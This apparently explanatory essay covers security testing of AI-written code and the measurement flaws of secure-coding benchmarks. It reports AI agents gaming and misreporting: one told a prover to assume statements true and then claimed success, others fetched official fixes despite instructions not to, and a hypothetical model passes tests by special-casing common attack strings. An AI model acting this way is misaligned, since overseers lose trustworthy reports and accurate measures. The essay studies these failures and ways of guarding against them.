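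TIMECOP, another of the tools, marks the secret key as uninitialised memory and uses a memory checker to report every branch or memory access that depends on the key, without measuring time. This identifies the line of code responsible, which dudect can't do, but 67% of the alerts that Adjonyo and colleagues checked by hand were false positives. Many arose because a stored key also contains public data.

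Testers should run these checks on the compiled program. *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports that ordinary compilers undo the protections that programmers write, for instance by adding an early exit to a loop. It found such problems on every processor architecture, compiler version and optimisation level tested. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes a compiler that enforces constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Its evaluation combines statistical measurements with static timing analysis of the compiled program.

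Philipp's project used such checks with coding agents, which ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. The prover verified all 49,280 required statements about the code. For most of the software, these proofs only rule out errors such as invalid memory access. For some parts, they also establish that the result is correct, but none of the proofs cover running time. Philipp therefore combined TIMECOP and dudect into a pass/fail check and added it to the loop in which an agent revises its code until every check passes. The code it checked included the AES cipher and several key-exchange methods.

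Without this check, the agents would have had no sign that their code leaked through timing. Philipp describes the result as validated, not proven, because the two tools would miss any leak they don't exercise. The faults he describes in detail are functional, so the project is better evidence that a timing gate is practical than of how many leaks one catches.

### How the families compare

The ratings in the table assume that the tester has the equipment and knows the policy and, for differential testing, that the other program doesn't share the fault. An asterisk marks a rating based on an experiment or real use in which the method found faults of that kind. The other ratings are based on reasoning. The last column gives the joint pass rate in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, pooled over the six agents.

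| Weakness family | Equipment | Property-based | Metamorphic | Differential | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Memory checker | good* | fair | fair | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Planted files | good | good | good | 24.3% |
| Injection | Markers, test database, browser | good | good | good | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Marker file, listener | fair | poor | fair | 19.0% |
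| Access control | Second user account | fair | good* | good | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Decoy server | good | good | fair | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Planted secrets, second copy | fair | good* | fair | 0.7% |
| Resource exhaustion | Clock or instruction counter | good | good | fair | 0% (one scenario) |
| Weak cryptography | Second implementation, adjustable clock | fair | fair | fair* | no tasks |
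| Hard-coded secrets | Second installation | poor | fair | poor | no tasks |
| Race conditions | Repeated runs, control over timing | fair | poor | poor | no tasks |
| Timing leaks | Instruction counter or precise clock | poor | good* | poor | no tasks |

The asterisk for memory safety is based on fuzzing, and the asterisk for information exposure is based on tests that Hriţcu and colleagues ran on simplified computers. Neither shows how well the method works on ordinary AI-written code.

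Wu and colleagues attribute the differences between vulnerability families to whether the defence is part of ordinary good coding or depends on a separate policy. A careful agent includes a bounds check without being asked because it is part of writing a loop well, but the agent can't tell from the code which data a reply may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. The reminder runs support this explanation, since the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization but stayed near the bottom on information exposure and request forgery.

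The explanation fits the extremes better than the middle. The YAML task needs only a different parser setting, a defence as local as a bounds check, yet agents secured deserialization tasks about as rarely as access-control tasks. Within injection, they secured 34.7% of the tasks about operating-system commands but only 4.9% of those about code injection, where outside text runs as program code. The familiarity of a defence probably matters too. Some figures also come from few cases, such as the 0.7% for information exposure, which is one success in 144 attempts.

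The benchmark also leaves out the policy on purpose. In a real request, someone who wanted LocalAI to read only its models folder might well say so. The lowest figures therefore partly reflect missing information that even a better programmer would have had to ask for or guess.

Tests are weak in the same vulnerability families as agents only until someone writes down the policy. A rule such as "reports never contain passwords" is easy to test once it is written. Wu and colleagues could measure the 0.7% only because their hidden tests detect the exposures. Writing down the policy therefore helps most in the families where agents do worst.

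Flaws in cryptography, race conditions and timing are hard to detect for a different reason. The requirement is agreed, but violations are hard to see. Tokens should be unpredictable, for example, but a predictable token looks like any other. Wu and colleagues listed race conditions among the priority weaknesses for C, C++ and Go, but none of the 150 scenarios in their final benchmark covers them. The benchmark can't be used to measure how often agents make mistakes in these three areas.

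### Where static analysis and human review do better

Static analysis has the advantage when a fault is visible in a program's text but rarely affects how the program behaves. A search for MD5, a private key or an unsafe YAML parser needs no test inputs. Analysers can also trace outside input through a program to a dangerous operation, such as a database command, even in code that no test reaches. Adjonyo and colleagues had good results finding timing leaks with BINSEC/REL2, which analyses the compiled program with symbols in place of secret values. Every alert they checked by hand was a real violation, though the sample was small and the tool often ran out of time or memory.

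Security warnings help only if developers act on them. Wienczkowski cites a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the security warnings. At Google, developers tended to dismiss or switch off analysers when more than about 10% of the warnings were false. Searching narrowly for a few serious mistakes is therefore more useful than reporting a long list of possible mistakes.

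Human review is necessary to decide what the program should do. In Philipp's project, a person noticed that when proofs failed, an agent had told the prover to assume the statements were true and then reported success. People also have to compare a specification with the standard it is meant to follow, because a program can fully satisfy a wrong specification.

People also have to decide the order of steps in a business process. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues give the example of a pay-per-view service, where it may be unclear whether a customer can watch a film while the payment is pending. If the owner decides that they can't, the tester can write a property that no film plays before its payment has cleared.

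## Checking the tests and running them on each change

Once a service's owner has decided what it may do, a team can test every later change against those decisions. Coding agents usually submit their work as pull requests, so the team can run the tests before merging it. Suppose an agent has submitted version B of the file service after someone asked it to tidy the code. The work then goes in this order:

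1. Name the policies the change could affect. The edited function returns file contents, so the policy on who may read which file applies, and so does the rule that strangers must not learn which files exist. Also write down what behaviour the request was meant to change. For a request to tidy code, that is nothing.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same requests, and list every request that only the new version serves.
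3. Run the standing tests, which are the properties and metamorphic relations that the team keeps for those policies. If one fails, run it on the old version too. A failure there means the vulnerability is older than the change.
4. Decide whether each alarm is a regression, an intended change or a mistake in the test.
5. Turn each confirmed regression into a permanent test. Check that it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one.

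In step 2, the old version needs its own copy of the whole project. Suppose both versions call the same helper function to check permissions, and the agent has edited that helper. If the old version runs with the edited helper, both versions will give the same results and the comparison will miss any regression the edit caused.

Step 2 should also include some tests written for the change itself. Becker and colleagues found that tests written with knowledge of a change failed on the changed code about four times as often as tests written only for the old version, although many of those failures were false alarms.

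### Who writes the tests and where to keep them

The times in this table are suggested starting points for a small service.

| Step | Who does it | Where the result goes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the policies | The service's owner, perhaps from an agent's draft | Protected repository | 5 minutes |
| Compare old and new | A second agent, which sees the user's original request | Temporary storage, until someone has judged the alarms | 10 minutes of computing |
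| Write and run the standing tests | A tester or second agent writes them before seeing the change, and the owner approves them | Protected repository | 2 minutes of computing before merging, several hours overnight |
| Judge the alarms | The owner, or the person who requested the change | A log that gives the reason for each decision | 5 minutes per alarm |
| Add permanent tests | Whoever judged the alarm | Protected repository | A few seconds per run |

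The protected repository is a separate store that the coding agent's account can't change. The test server takes its tests from there and ignores any copies in the pull request. The repository must also hold the generators and the settings that select which tests to run, because otherwise an agent that can't edit a test might still switch it off. Telling the agent to leave the tests alone isn't enough, since Endor Labs caught agents retrieving official fixes despite explicit instructions not to.

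The coding agent can still write its own tests to find ordinary bugs, but those tests shouldn't be used to decide whether the change is secure. If the policy changes, the owner updates the protected tests separately.

In *property testing like afl*, the blogger nelhage argues that a test that has passed should keep passing until something meaningful changes, and that any failure must be easy to reproduce. A test that draws new random inputs on every run can break both rules. The team can solve this by choosing a seed, the number that determines a generator's random choices, when the pull request arrives and using it for every rerun for that pull request. The overnight runs use new seeds, so they keep trying new inputs without blocking unrelated changes.

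Two minutes is plenty when a test calls a function directly. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) ran 12 sets of property tests on an air traffic control simulator, with 9,870 generated scenarios, in about 1.4 seconds. Tests of a complete website can take days, as they did on Jenkins, so a team has to spread them over many nights.

Meta also does its most compute-intensive work overnight. A model picks out the riskiest changes submitted the day before, and the system generates tests for them on spare computers. A team that copies this should wait for the results before merging a change that affects a security policy.

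### How many alarms to expect

Suppose agents submit 200 changes, of which 10 contain a security regression. The tests have a detection rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 8%. The expected numbers are

10 × 0.70 = 7 real alarms

and

190 × 0.08 ≈ 15 false alarms.

That makes about 22 alarms, of which 7 are real. The tests miss the other 3 regressions, which are among the roughly 178 changes that raise no alarm.

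The next table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 15.2 | 32% | 3 |
| Only 2 regressions in 200 changes | 1.4 | 15.8 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Detection rate of 90% | 9 | 15.2 | 37% | 1 |
| False-rejection rate of 2% | 7 | 3.8 | 65% | 3 |

When regressions are rare, most alarms will be false even if the tests are fairly good. That may be acceptable. At five minutes each, 15 false alarms per 200 changes take 75 minutes to check, a small burden compared with letting 7 regressions through. Meta's engineers accepted alarms that were real less often, 8 times out of 41.

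The time needed to dismiss an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Becker and colleagues note that an engineer takes far longer to decide whether some items in a large data structure should have changed order than whether a value should have switched from true to false. They estimate that a team could therefore tolerate about ten times as many false alarms of the true-or-false kind. An alarm about access is usually quick to judge if it lists the person, the file, and the old and new replies.

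False alarms also accumulate as a team adds tests. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails on 0.4% of secure changes, independently of the others, at least one will fail on about 7.7% of those changes (1 − 0.996²⁰). Each permanent test therefore has to be very reliable.

Becker and colleagues examined 600 test failures by hand and found recurring signs of a false alarm. Some tests failed unless a function was private or was called an exact number of times. Others used a broken stand-in for part of the program, or failed because a server was down. A team can repair such tests once it notices the pattern, which is one reason to log every decision about an alarm. No system in the 55 studies Wienczkowski surveyed used engineers' decisions about alarms to improve its later tests.

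### Putting faults in on purpose

A test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Mutation testing checks for this by running the tests on mutants, like the ones Meta builds for its catching tests. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. For this to happen, the test must run the altered code, the change must affect the program's state, and that effect must reach something the test checks.

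Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can catch these equivalent mutants, so the mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants that compile − equivalent mutants).

No method can identify every equivalent mutant. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) follows the usual practice of having people inspect a sample of the mutants that the tests missed.

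The table below lists seven changes to version A of the file service. The marker check is assumed to use a generator that requests existing files belonging to several users.

| Change to version A | Four fixed tests | Marker check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission check | caught | caught |
| Remove the path check | caught | caught |
| Leave the final slash out of the path check | missed | caught |
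| Look up shares by owner instead of by file | missed | caught |
| Reply "not found" before checking permission | missed | missed |
| Refuse every request for another user's file | caught | missed |
| Swap the order of the two checks | equivalent | equivalent |

The fixed tests catch 3 of the 6 non-equivalent mutants, the marker check catches 4, and the two together catch 5. The mutant that both miss reveals which files exist, so the team needs to add the noninterference test that compares mallory's replies with and without a particular file.

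### Mutants for security

General mutation tools make simple changes. Cosmic Ray, a widely used tool for Python, deletes statements, replaces constants and alters the program's control flow. Such changes could remove a permission check, but they wouldn't normally turn a safe database query into one built by pasting in the user's text.

A tester can write that mutant by hand. It behaves correctly for a name like "alice", so only a test that sends a quotation mark or similar input can catch it. Running the always-true relation on this mutant also shows whether the test database has the second author that the relation needs.

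Other useful mutants replace a restricted YAML parser with the default one, join a list of command arguments into a single string for the shell, or stop a password comparison at the first wrong character. The vulnerable code from before a past fix is an especially good mutant, because a developer actually made that mistake.

In *Etna* (2026), Keles, Shi and colleagues describe a system for comparing property-based testing tools. It uses mutants written by hand so that each is known to break a stated property. They prefer mutants to code coverage because running more code doesn't always find more bugs, as the fixed tests for version B showed.

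A mutation score for security should count only mutants that break the security property. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, propose this rule in general form. For a property *φ*, a test catches a mutant only if the original program's behaviour on that test satisfies *φ* and the mutant's violates it. The score is then

mutants caught in this way / mutants that some valid test could catch in this way.

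One experiment used a model of a car's automatic transmission, which had to keep the engine and vehicle speeds below set limits. Many tests made a mutant's speeds differ from the original's without exceeding a limit. An ordinary mutation score would count those mutants as caught, although those tests never triggered the dangerous behaviour.

In the file service, four of the seven changes let someone receive text from a file that they don't own and that hasn't been shared with them. The marker check catches all four, and the fixed tests catch two. A change that refuses every request for another user's file isn't counted among the four, because it breaks the service without exposing anything.

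### Meta's tests for privacy faults

Writing good mutants by hand takes time, so Meta has used a language model for it. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH that builds tests against privacy faults. It uses the model in three ways:

1. The model receives a section of code, its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault. It writes a version of the code with a similar fault.
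2. If the faulty version still passes the existing tests, the model judges whether it really behaves differently from the original.
3. If it does, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version. ACH runs the test on both and keeps it only if it does so reliably.

Late in 2024, Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 sections of Android code from Meta's products. It produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests and classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original. It then generated 571 tests from these 4,660, about one for every eight. Of the tests, 277 ran no additional lines of code, so a team that kept only tests that increase coverage would have discarded them. ACH caught 15% of the mutants, compared with 2.4% for an older Meta system designed to increase coverage.

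The model sometimes added a comment instead of a fault. In a sample of 381 mutants that Foster and colleagues checked by hand, 93 differed from the original only by a comment, such as one describing a bug that the code didn't contain. Removing comments before comparing the versions exposes these mutants.

Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely related. They often accepted the unrelated tests because those covered another edge case. These figures measure how useful the tests seemed to engineers, not how many real privacy faults the tests later caught. A team that uses this method for security should also run the marker check or a similar property on each mutant, to confirm that the fault causes the intended harm.

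### Expected values that move with the fault

Canedo's August 2026 study shows how a sensible property test can be unable to fail. Canedo added property tests to a simulator that already had 3,819 hand-written tests. To learn what the new tests contributed, Canedo put faults into four parts of the simulator and ran the two kinds of test separately.

| Part of the simulator | Mutants | Caught by property tests | Caught by hand-written tests | Caught only by property tests |
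|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding patterns | 46 | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Steadying a flickering signal | 19 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Angle arithmetic | 50 | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 264 | 54 | 90 | 2 |

Of the 366 distinct mutants, the property tests caught 3 that the hand-written tests missed, and the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property tests missed.

A holding pattern is a racetrack-shaped circuit that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. Its width should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and one property test allowed a difference of 6%. The test calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turning-radius function with the simulated aircraft's current speed.

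Suppose a fault makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. The circuit becomes 24% too narrow, but the expected width shrinks by the same proportion, so the test passes. If *m* is the measured width, *e* is the expected width and the fault multiplies both by *k*, then

*km* / *ke* = *m* / *e*.

The ratio never changes, so no number of generated inputs can reveal the fault.

Canedo repaired the tests by calculating their expected values from published aviation rules, without adding checks. The repaired tests caught 21 of the 46 holding-pattern mutants, up from 12. Canedo also did the reverse with the signal tests, changing a good test to read the program's timer instead of keeping its own. The number of mutants caught fell from 18 to 14 out of 19.

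For the same reason, the marker check keeps its own record of shares, and the old version in step 2 must run entirely on old code.

Expected values taken from the code under test explain only part of the result. Canedo found six such cases, but only two made much difference. Many other holding-pattern mutants survived because the property tests never called the functions that contained them. In angle arithmetic, the hand-written tests had already caught every non-equivalent mutant, so the property tests had none left to catch.

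The collision-avoidance mutants were the most useful, because both kinds of test failed to detect 165 of them. Many were in the code that decides which of two aircraft should climb and which should descend. Canedo wrote a property requiring the two aircraft to receive opposite instructions, and it failed on the unmutated program. When both aircraft were approaching to land, the simulator could instruct both to climb.

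This fault was not visible in the simulator's log. The log showed opposite instructions in all 147 recorded cases because the simulator logged them before a later step changed them. A security test can miss a fault in the same way if it checks only for a log entry of "refused" and not what the user received.

One person wrote the simulator and both kinds of test, with help from AI models, so the figure of 3 in 366 may reflect this project more than it reflects property-based testing. The repair experiments are stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time and used the same mutants before and after.

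### Many catches per test, few new ones

The results in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) sound much more favourable. Across 40 Python projects, the average property test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which is usually a hand-written test of one small part of a program.

Both results can be true because one counts catches per test and the other counts mutants that no other test caught. In Canedo's angle arithmetic, 43 property tests caught 40 mutants, or 0.93 each, while the 1,708 hand-written tests that ran the same code caught 48, or about 0.03 each. The property tests caught about 33 times as many mutants per test, but none that the hand-written tests missed. In the other three parts, property tests caught between 6 and 21 times as many mutants per test. These ratios somewhat overstate the property tests'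 advantage, because many of the hand-written tests ran the code only incidentally.

The totals from the Python projects also favour unit tests. According to Canedo, the two kinds of test together caught 1,610 mutants in Ravi and Coblenz's study. Unit tests caught 1,365 and property tests 467, so property tests must have caught 245 that the unit tests missed, or 15% of the total. In Canedo's simulator, the equivalent figure is 3 out of 187, or less than 2%. In both studies, property tests caught many mutants per test but couldn't replace hand-written tests. How much they add probably depends on the project and on how thorough its existing tests are.

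Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants caught by property tests were caught within the first 20 inputs. Most of these mutants were evidently easy to trigger, but a security test can need many more inputs. The prefix fault, for example, affects only one input in 1,000 with the file-path tokens used earlier.

Their most productive property tests checked for exceptions, whether a collection included an item, or the type of a result. Version B returns the right type and raises no exceptions, so two of these three kinds of test would miss both its faults. A high score on general mutants is therefore weak evidence that tests will catch a security regression.

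### When to stop

If a test passes on every one of *n* random inputs, the tester can use the earlier formula to calculate how large *p*, the chance that one input causes a failure, might still be. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 passing runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.1%. But *p* is the chance of failure for an input drawn by this generator, and attackers choose their own inputs. Version B, which gives away other users' files, would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests with random 19-character file names, and the calculation would still be correct.

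A second calculation estimates how much new behaviour the generator has yet to find. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme applies it to software. The tester counts the behaviours that have appeared exactly once, *f*₁, and divides by the number of runs:

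chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

If 4 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 100,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 4 in 100,000. A behaviour could be a path through the program or a kind of reply. If no test has failed so far, a failure would also be a new behaviour, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a failure.

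With no failures in 100,000 runs, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of 3 in 100,000, which is about the same. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue. If 400 behaviours had appeared only once, the generator would still be finding new behaviour often, and it would be too early to stop. *STADS* (2018), which introduced Böhme's approach, gives an example with 447 such behaviours in 63.6 million inputs after twelve hours, or about 7 in a million. After another twelve hours, the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million.

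The estimate can be far too high when the tester counts lines of code as behaviours, because a single unusual input may run hundreds of new lines. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 1,021 lines have run exactly once after 100 inputs. The formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They propose instead counting the inputs that ran at least one of those lines. There are 3, so the estimate becomes 3%. In their experiments on eight programs, this method's typical error was a fifth as large as the error from counting lines.

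Both calculations cover only failures that the test can recognise. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives a user extra privileges but not detect it, because nothing in the test checks for extra privileges. Böhme also describes meeting a company whose fuzzing product helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the researchers mostly decided from experience.

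A more practical way to choose the length of a run is to measure how reliably it finds security mutants. Keles and colleagues give each testing method 60 seconds to find a mutant, repeat the trial ten times, and count the mutant as found only if all ten trials succeed. On the prefix fault, a trial of 3,000 inputs from the token generator succeeds about 95% of the time, so all ten trials succeed only about 60% of the time. With 100 inputs per trial from the generator that requests existing files, all ten succeed more than 99.9% of the time, so here too, improving the generator helps more than lengthening the run.

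## What this means for benchmarks of secure coding

A benchmark's security score is the share of programs that pass its security tests. The share that are really secure can be quite different, because tests miss some vulnerable programs and wrongly reject some secure ones. Let *s* be the true share of secure programs, *D* the detection rate and *R* the false-rejection rate. A secure program passes with probability 1 − *R* and a vulnerable one with probability 1 − *D*, so

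observed pass rate = *s*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *D*).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies it to AI judges, traces the usual correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The table works through two invented comparisons between an older and a newer model.

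| Model | True secure rate | *D* | *R* | Secure and passes | Vulnerable and passes | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, older | 40% | 70% | 20% | 32% | 18% | **50%** |
| Case 1, newer | 50% | 70% | 20% | 40% | 15% | **55%** |
| Case 2, older | 40% | 90% | 0% | 40% | 6% | **46%** |
| Case 2, newer | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 24% | **64%** |

In case 1, a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 5. Rearranging the formula explains why:

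observed pass rate = (1 − *D*) + *s*(*D* − *R*).

Any real difference shrinks by the factor *D* − *R*, which is 0.5 here. A model that never wrote secure code would score 30% on these tests, and one that always did would score 80%. The lower limit inflates scores most for models that rarely write secure code. With *D* at 90% and *R* at zero, a model that writes secure code 5% of the time would score 14.5%, nearly three times its true rate.

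Real security tests can be much better than those in case 1. Wang and colleagues measured both rates for the AuraForge study, and *D* − *R* comes to 0.82 for the maintainers' tests and 0.96 for the generated ones. Of all graded solutions, about 26% were secure, the maintainers' tests passed 23%, and the generated tests passed 26%.

An average can hide large differences within a benchmark, though. The maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 13% of secure solutions in Python and 24% in JavaScript. Given the detection rates measured for each language, a model whose working programs were actually secure 30% of the time in both languages would score about 29% in Python and 23% in JavaScript.

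The formula can also show how much test errors affect a published result. If the tests in the Last Secure Code Benchmark were wrong as often as the maintainers' tests, the best model's 25% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%, and most of its code would still be vulnerable.

### A gain that comes from the tests

In case 2, the newer model is no more secure than the older one, but its score is 18 points higher. It has learned to satisfy the tests, so they catch fewer of its vulnerable programs. For the file service, such a model might write code that refuses any file name containing "etc/passwd", because security tests often use it, and leave the faulty folder check unchanged.

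*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers used a static analyser's alerts to guide models in writing or revising code for 73 Python tasks. The share of working programs that raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided code. When a separate AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human verdicts, assessed the code, the security gain was significant in only two. With so few tasks, some of the other ten gains may have been real but too small to detect. Still, scoring the code with the same analyser that guided the models would have overstated the improvement.

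Tests lose some of their value in the same way when an agent can run them repeatedly. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 449 repair tasks. Of the model's initial patches that passed a set of generated tests, 21.8% failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests, more patches passed them, but 25.5% of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the failure rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. These increases are small and both models are old, but the direction is as expected.

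If *D* and *R* are known, a tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

*s* = (observed pass rate − (1 − *D*)) / (*D* − *R*).

This recovers the right answer in case 1, where (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.5 = 0.50. In case 2, it increases the false gain from 18 points to 20 if the tester measured *D* on the older model's programs and reuses it for the newer one. The newer model's corrected rate is then (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.9 = 0.60.

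Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. The paper compares two models' answers to exam questions, as marked by AI judges. For one judge marking biology answers, the equivalent of *D* − *R* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models could pick the wrong model as better with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both.

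The most direct check on a security benchmark is to have people attack a sample of the programs that passed. In case 2, the older model has 6 vulnerable programs in every 46 that pass, and the newer one has 24 in every 64. A careful review of 50 passing programs from each would find about 7 vulnerable programs from the older model and 19 from the newer. That difference would be enough to expose the false gain, if the reviewers try attacks that the tests don't include.

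### Tests that check the wrong thing

In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on secure code generation from 2021 to June 2026. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organises a field's results. They found that benchmarks have moved from matching suspicious patterns towards running real attacks. But most benchmarks still use static checks on short functions, so much of the security they report is "a property of the checker rather than of the code".

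The review distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between whether a program has the expected defence and whether it is secure. Programs that are secure by other means block the attack with a defence the evaluators did not expect. Programs that are compliant but vulnerable contain the expected defence, but the attack still works. A test that checks for the expected defence will wrongly reject the first kind and accept the second.

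Wu and colleagues found such tests in the collection that supplied most of the vulnerabilities for the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Some tests searched the source code for a keyword or the wording of an error message, and others never loaded the program. One suite looked for patterns in the text of a web page, and adding a single comment was enough for the vulnerable program to pass. Wu and colleagues therefore had both suites rewritten for every vulnerability they took from that collection.

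They also examined individual tests from other benchmarks. One SusVibes test checks whether the program calls a particular helper function. A safe solution that does the same work without the helper would fail, and a program that calls the helper but ignores the result might pass. In SALLM, a test for unauthorised file deletion checks for an error message but not whether the file still exists, so a program could delete the file, print the message and pass. CWEval has a better path traversal test, which creates real files, runs the program and checks what it returns. These are single examples, so they don't show which benchmark is best overall.

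Patir and colleagues turned 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 multiple-choice questions. All four systems they tested averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote working, secure code for only 41% of CWEval's short tasks and 4% of the web applications in BaxBench. Across ten models, higher quiz scores tended to go with better results on CWEval. A quiz may therefore help predict which model will do better, but it is a poor guide to how often a model's code is secure.

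### Programs that resist attack because they don't work

A benchmark that counts every failed attack as a sign of security will score broken programs as secure, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. Lunghi and colleagues found an example in BaxBench, where each server must be set to accept connections from other machines so that the tests can reach it. An analyser flags that setting as risky. When models received the alert, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task. The attacks then failed because they could no longer reach the server.

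Reporting security only for working programs removes this error but creates another, because a model can raise that figure by producing fewer working programs. Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on the 119 tasks of CWEval in several ways, including these three:

| Method | Code works | Share of working code that is secure | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 71.3% | 60.5% |
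| Model criticises and revises its own code | 59.7% | 95.8% | 57.1% |
| Model works as an agent that can edit files and run commands | 96.6% | 94.8% | 91.6% |

Self-criticism ranks best in the middle column, but its joint pass rate is slightly worse than the ordinary prompt's and much worse than the agent's. In one task, the self-criticising model replaced the required encryption method with a more modern one. The change was reasonable for security, but the rest of the system could no longer decrypt the result.

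The joint pass rate should therefore be the main score. Publishing the functional pass rate beside it lets readers see whether a low score comes from broken code or vulnerable code.

### Faults in grading and in the tasks

A correct test can still lead to a wrong verdict if the grading software misreads its result. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in SWE-bench, which identifies passing tests by searching the test run's printed output. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the software sometimes recorded part of a comment as the test's name. Such errors affected the recorded test lists for more than half the tasks in two widely used subsets, Lite and Verified. After correcting these errors, Yu and colleagues found 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had wrongly passed.

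They also had a language model write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the official fix. One task required a function to handle missing data in either of two lists, but the original test only covered data missing from both. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only one list was missing data.

Together, the two corrections exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Most scores moved by only a few points, but 18 of 44 rankings changed in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified. The leading agent in Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the former runner-up.

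In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct code. The company had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter out unsuitable tasks. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

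In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. For one of these tasks, the description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

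OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found.

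These audits concern functional tests, but some security benchmarks also take their tests from the change that fixed a bug, so they can have the same faults. In the AuraForge study, agents wrote at least one secure solution for 183 tasks. The maintainers' tests rejected all the secure solutions on 33 of those tasks, and the generated tests did so on four.

### Solutions that agents find or remember

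An agent can also pass a benchmark by finding the official solution. Wang and colleagues checked 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which agents could still access the solution but were told not to look for it. Agents retrieved it in 16% of the runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs.

Retrieving official solutions can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose a model writes working, secure code on 12% of tasks by itself but retrieves the official solution in 16% of runs, and every retrieved solution passes. Its score would be 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.12 = 26%, more than twice its unaided rate. Better security tests wouldn't correct this, because the retrieved code is secure.

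Wang and colleagues therefore left project history and spare copies of the solution out of their own training tasks, and they block internet access while the agent works. The tests run afterwards in a separate environment, where any changes the agent made to files that the tests use have no effect.

None of this removes what a model memorized in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce official fixes or details of task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning included a required setting that was missing from the task description and that the project introduced in a later release.

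Memorized code can raise or lower a model's score on a security benchmark. Some models reproduce a project's vulnerable code, as described earlier. The repaired version may appear more often in a newer model's training data, so that model's score could rise on old vulnerabilities even if it is no better at avoiding new ones.

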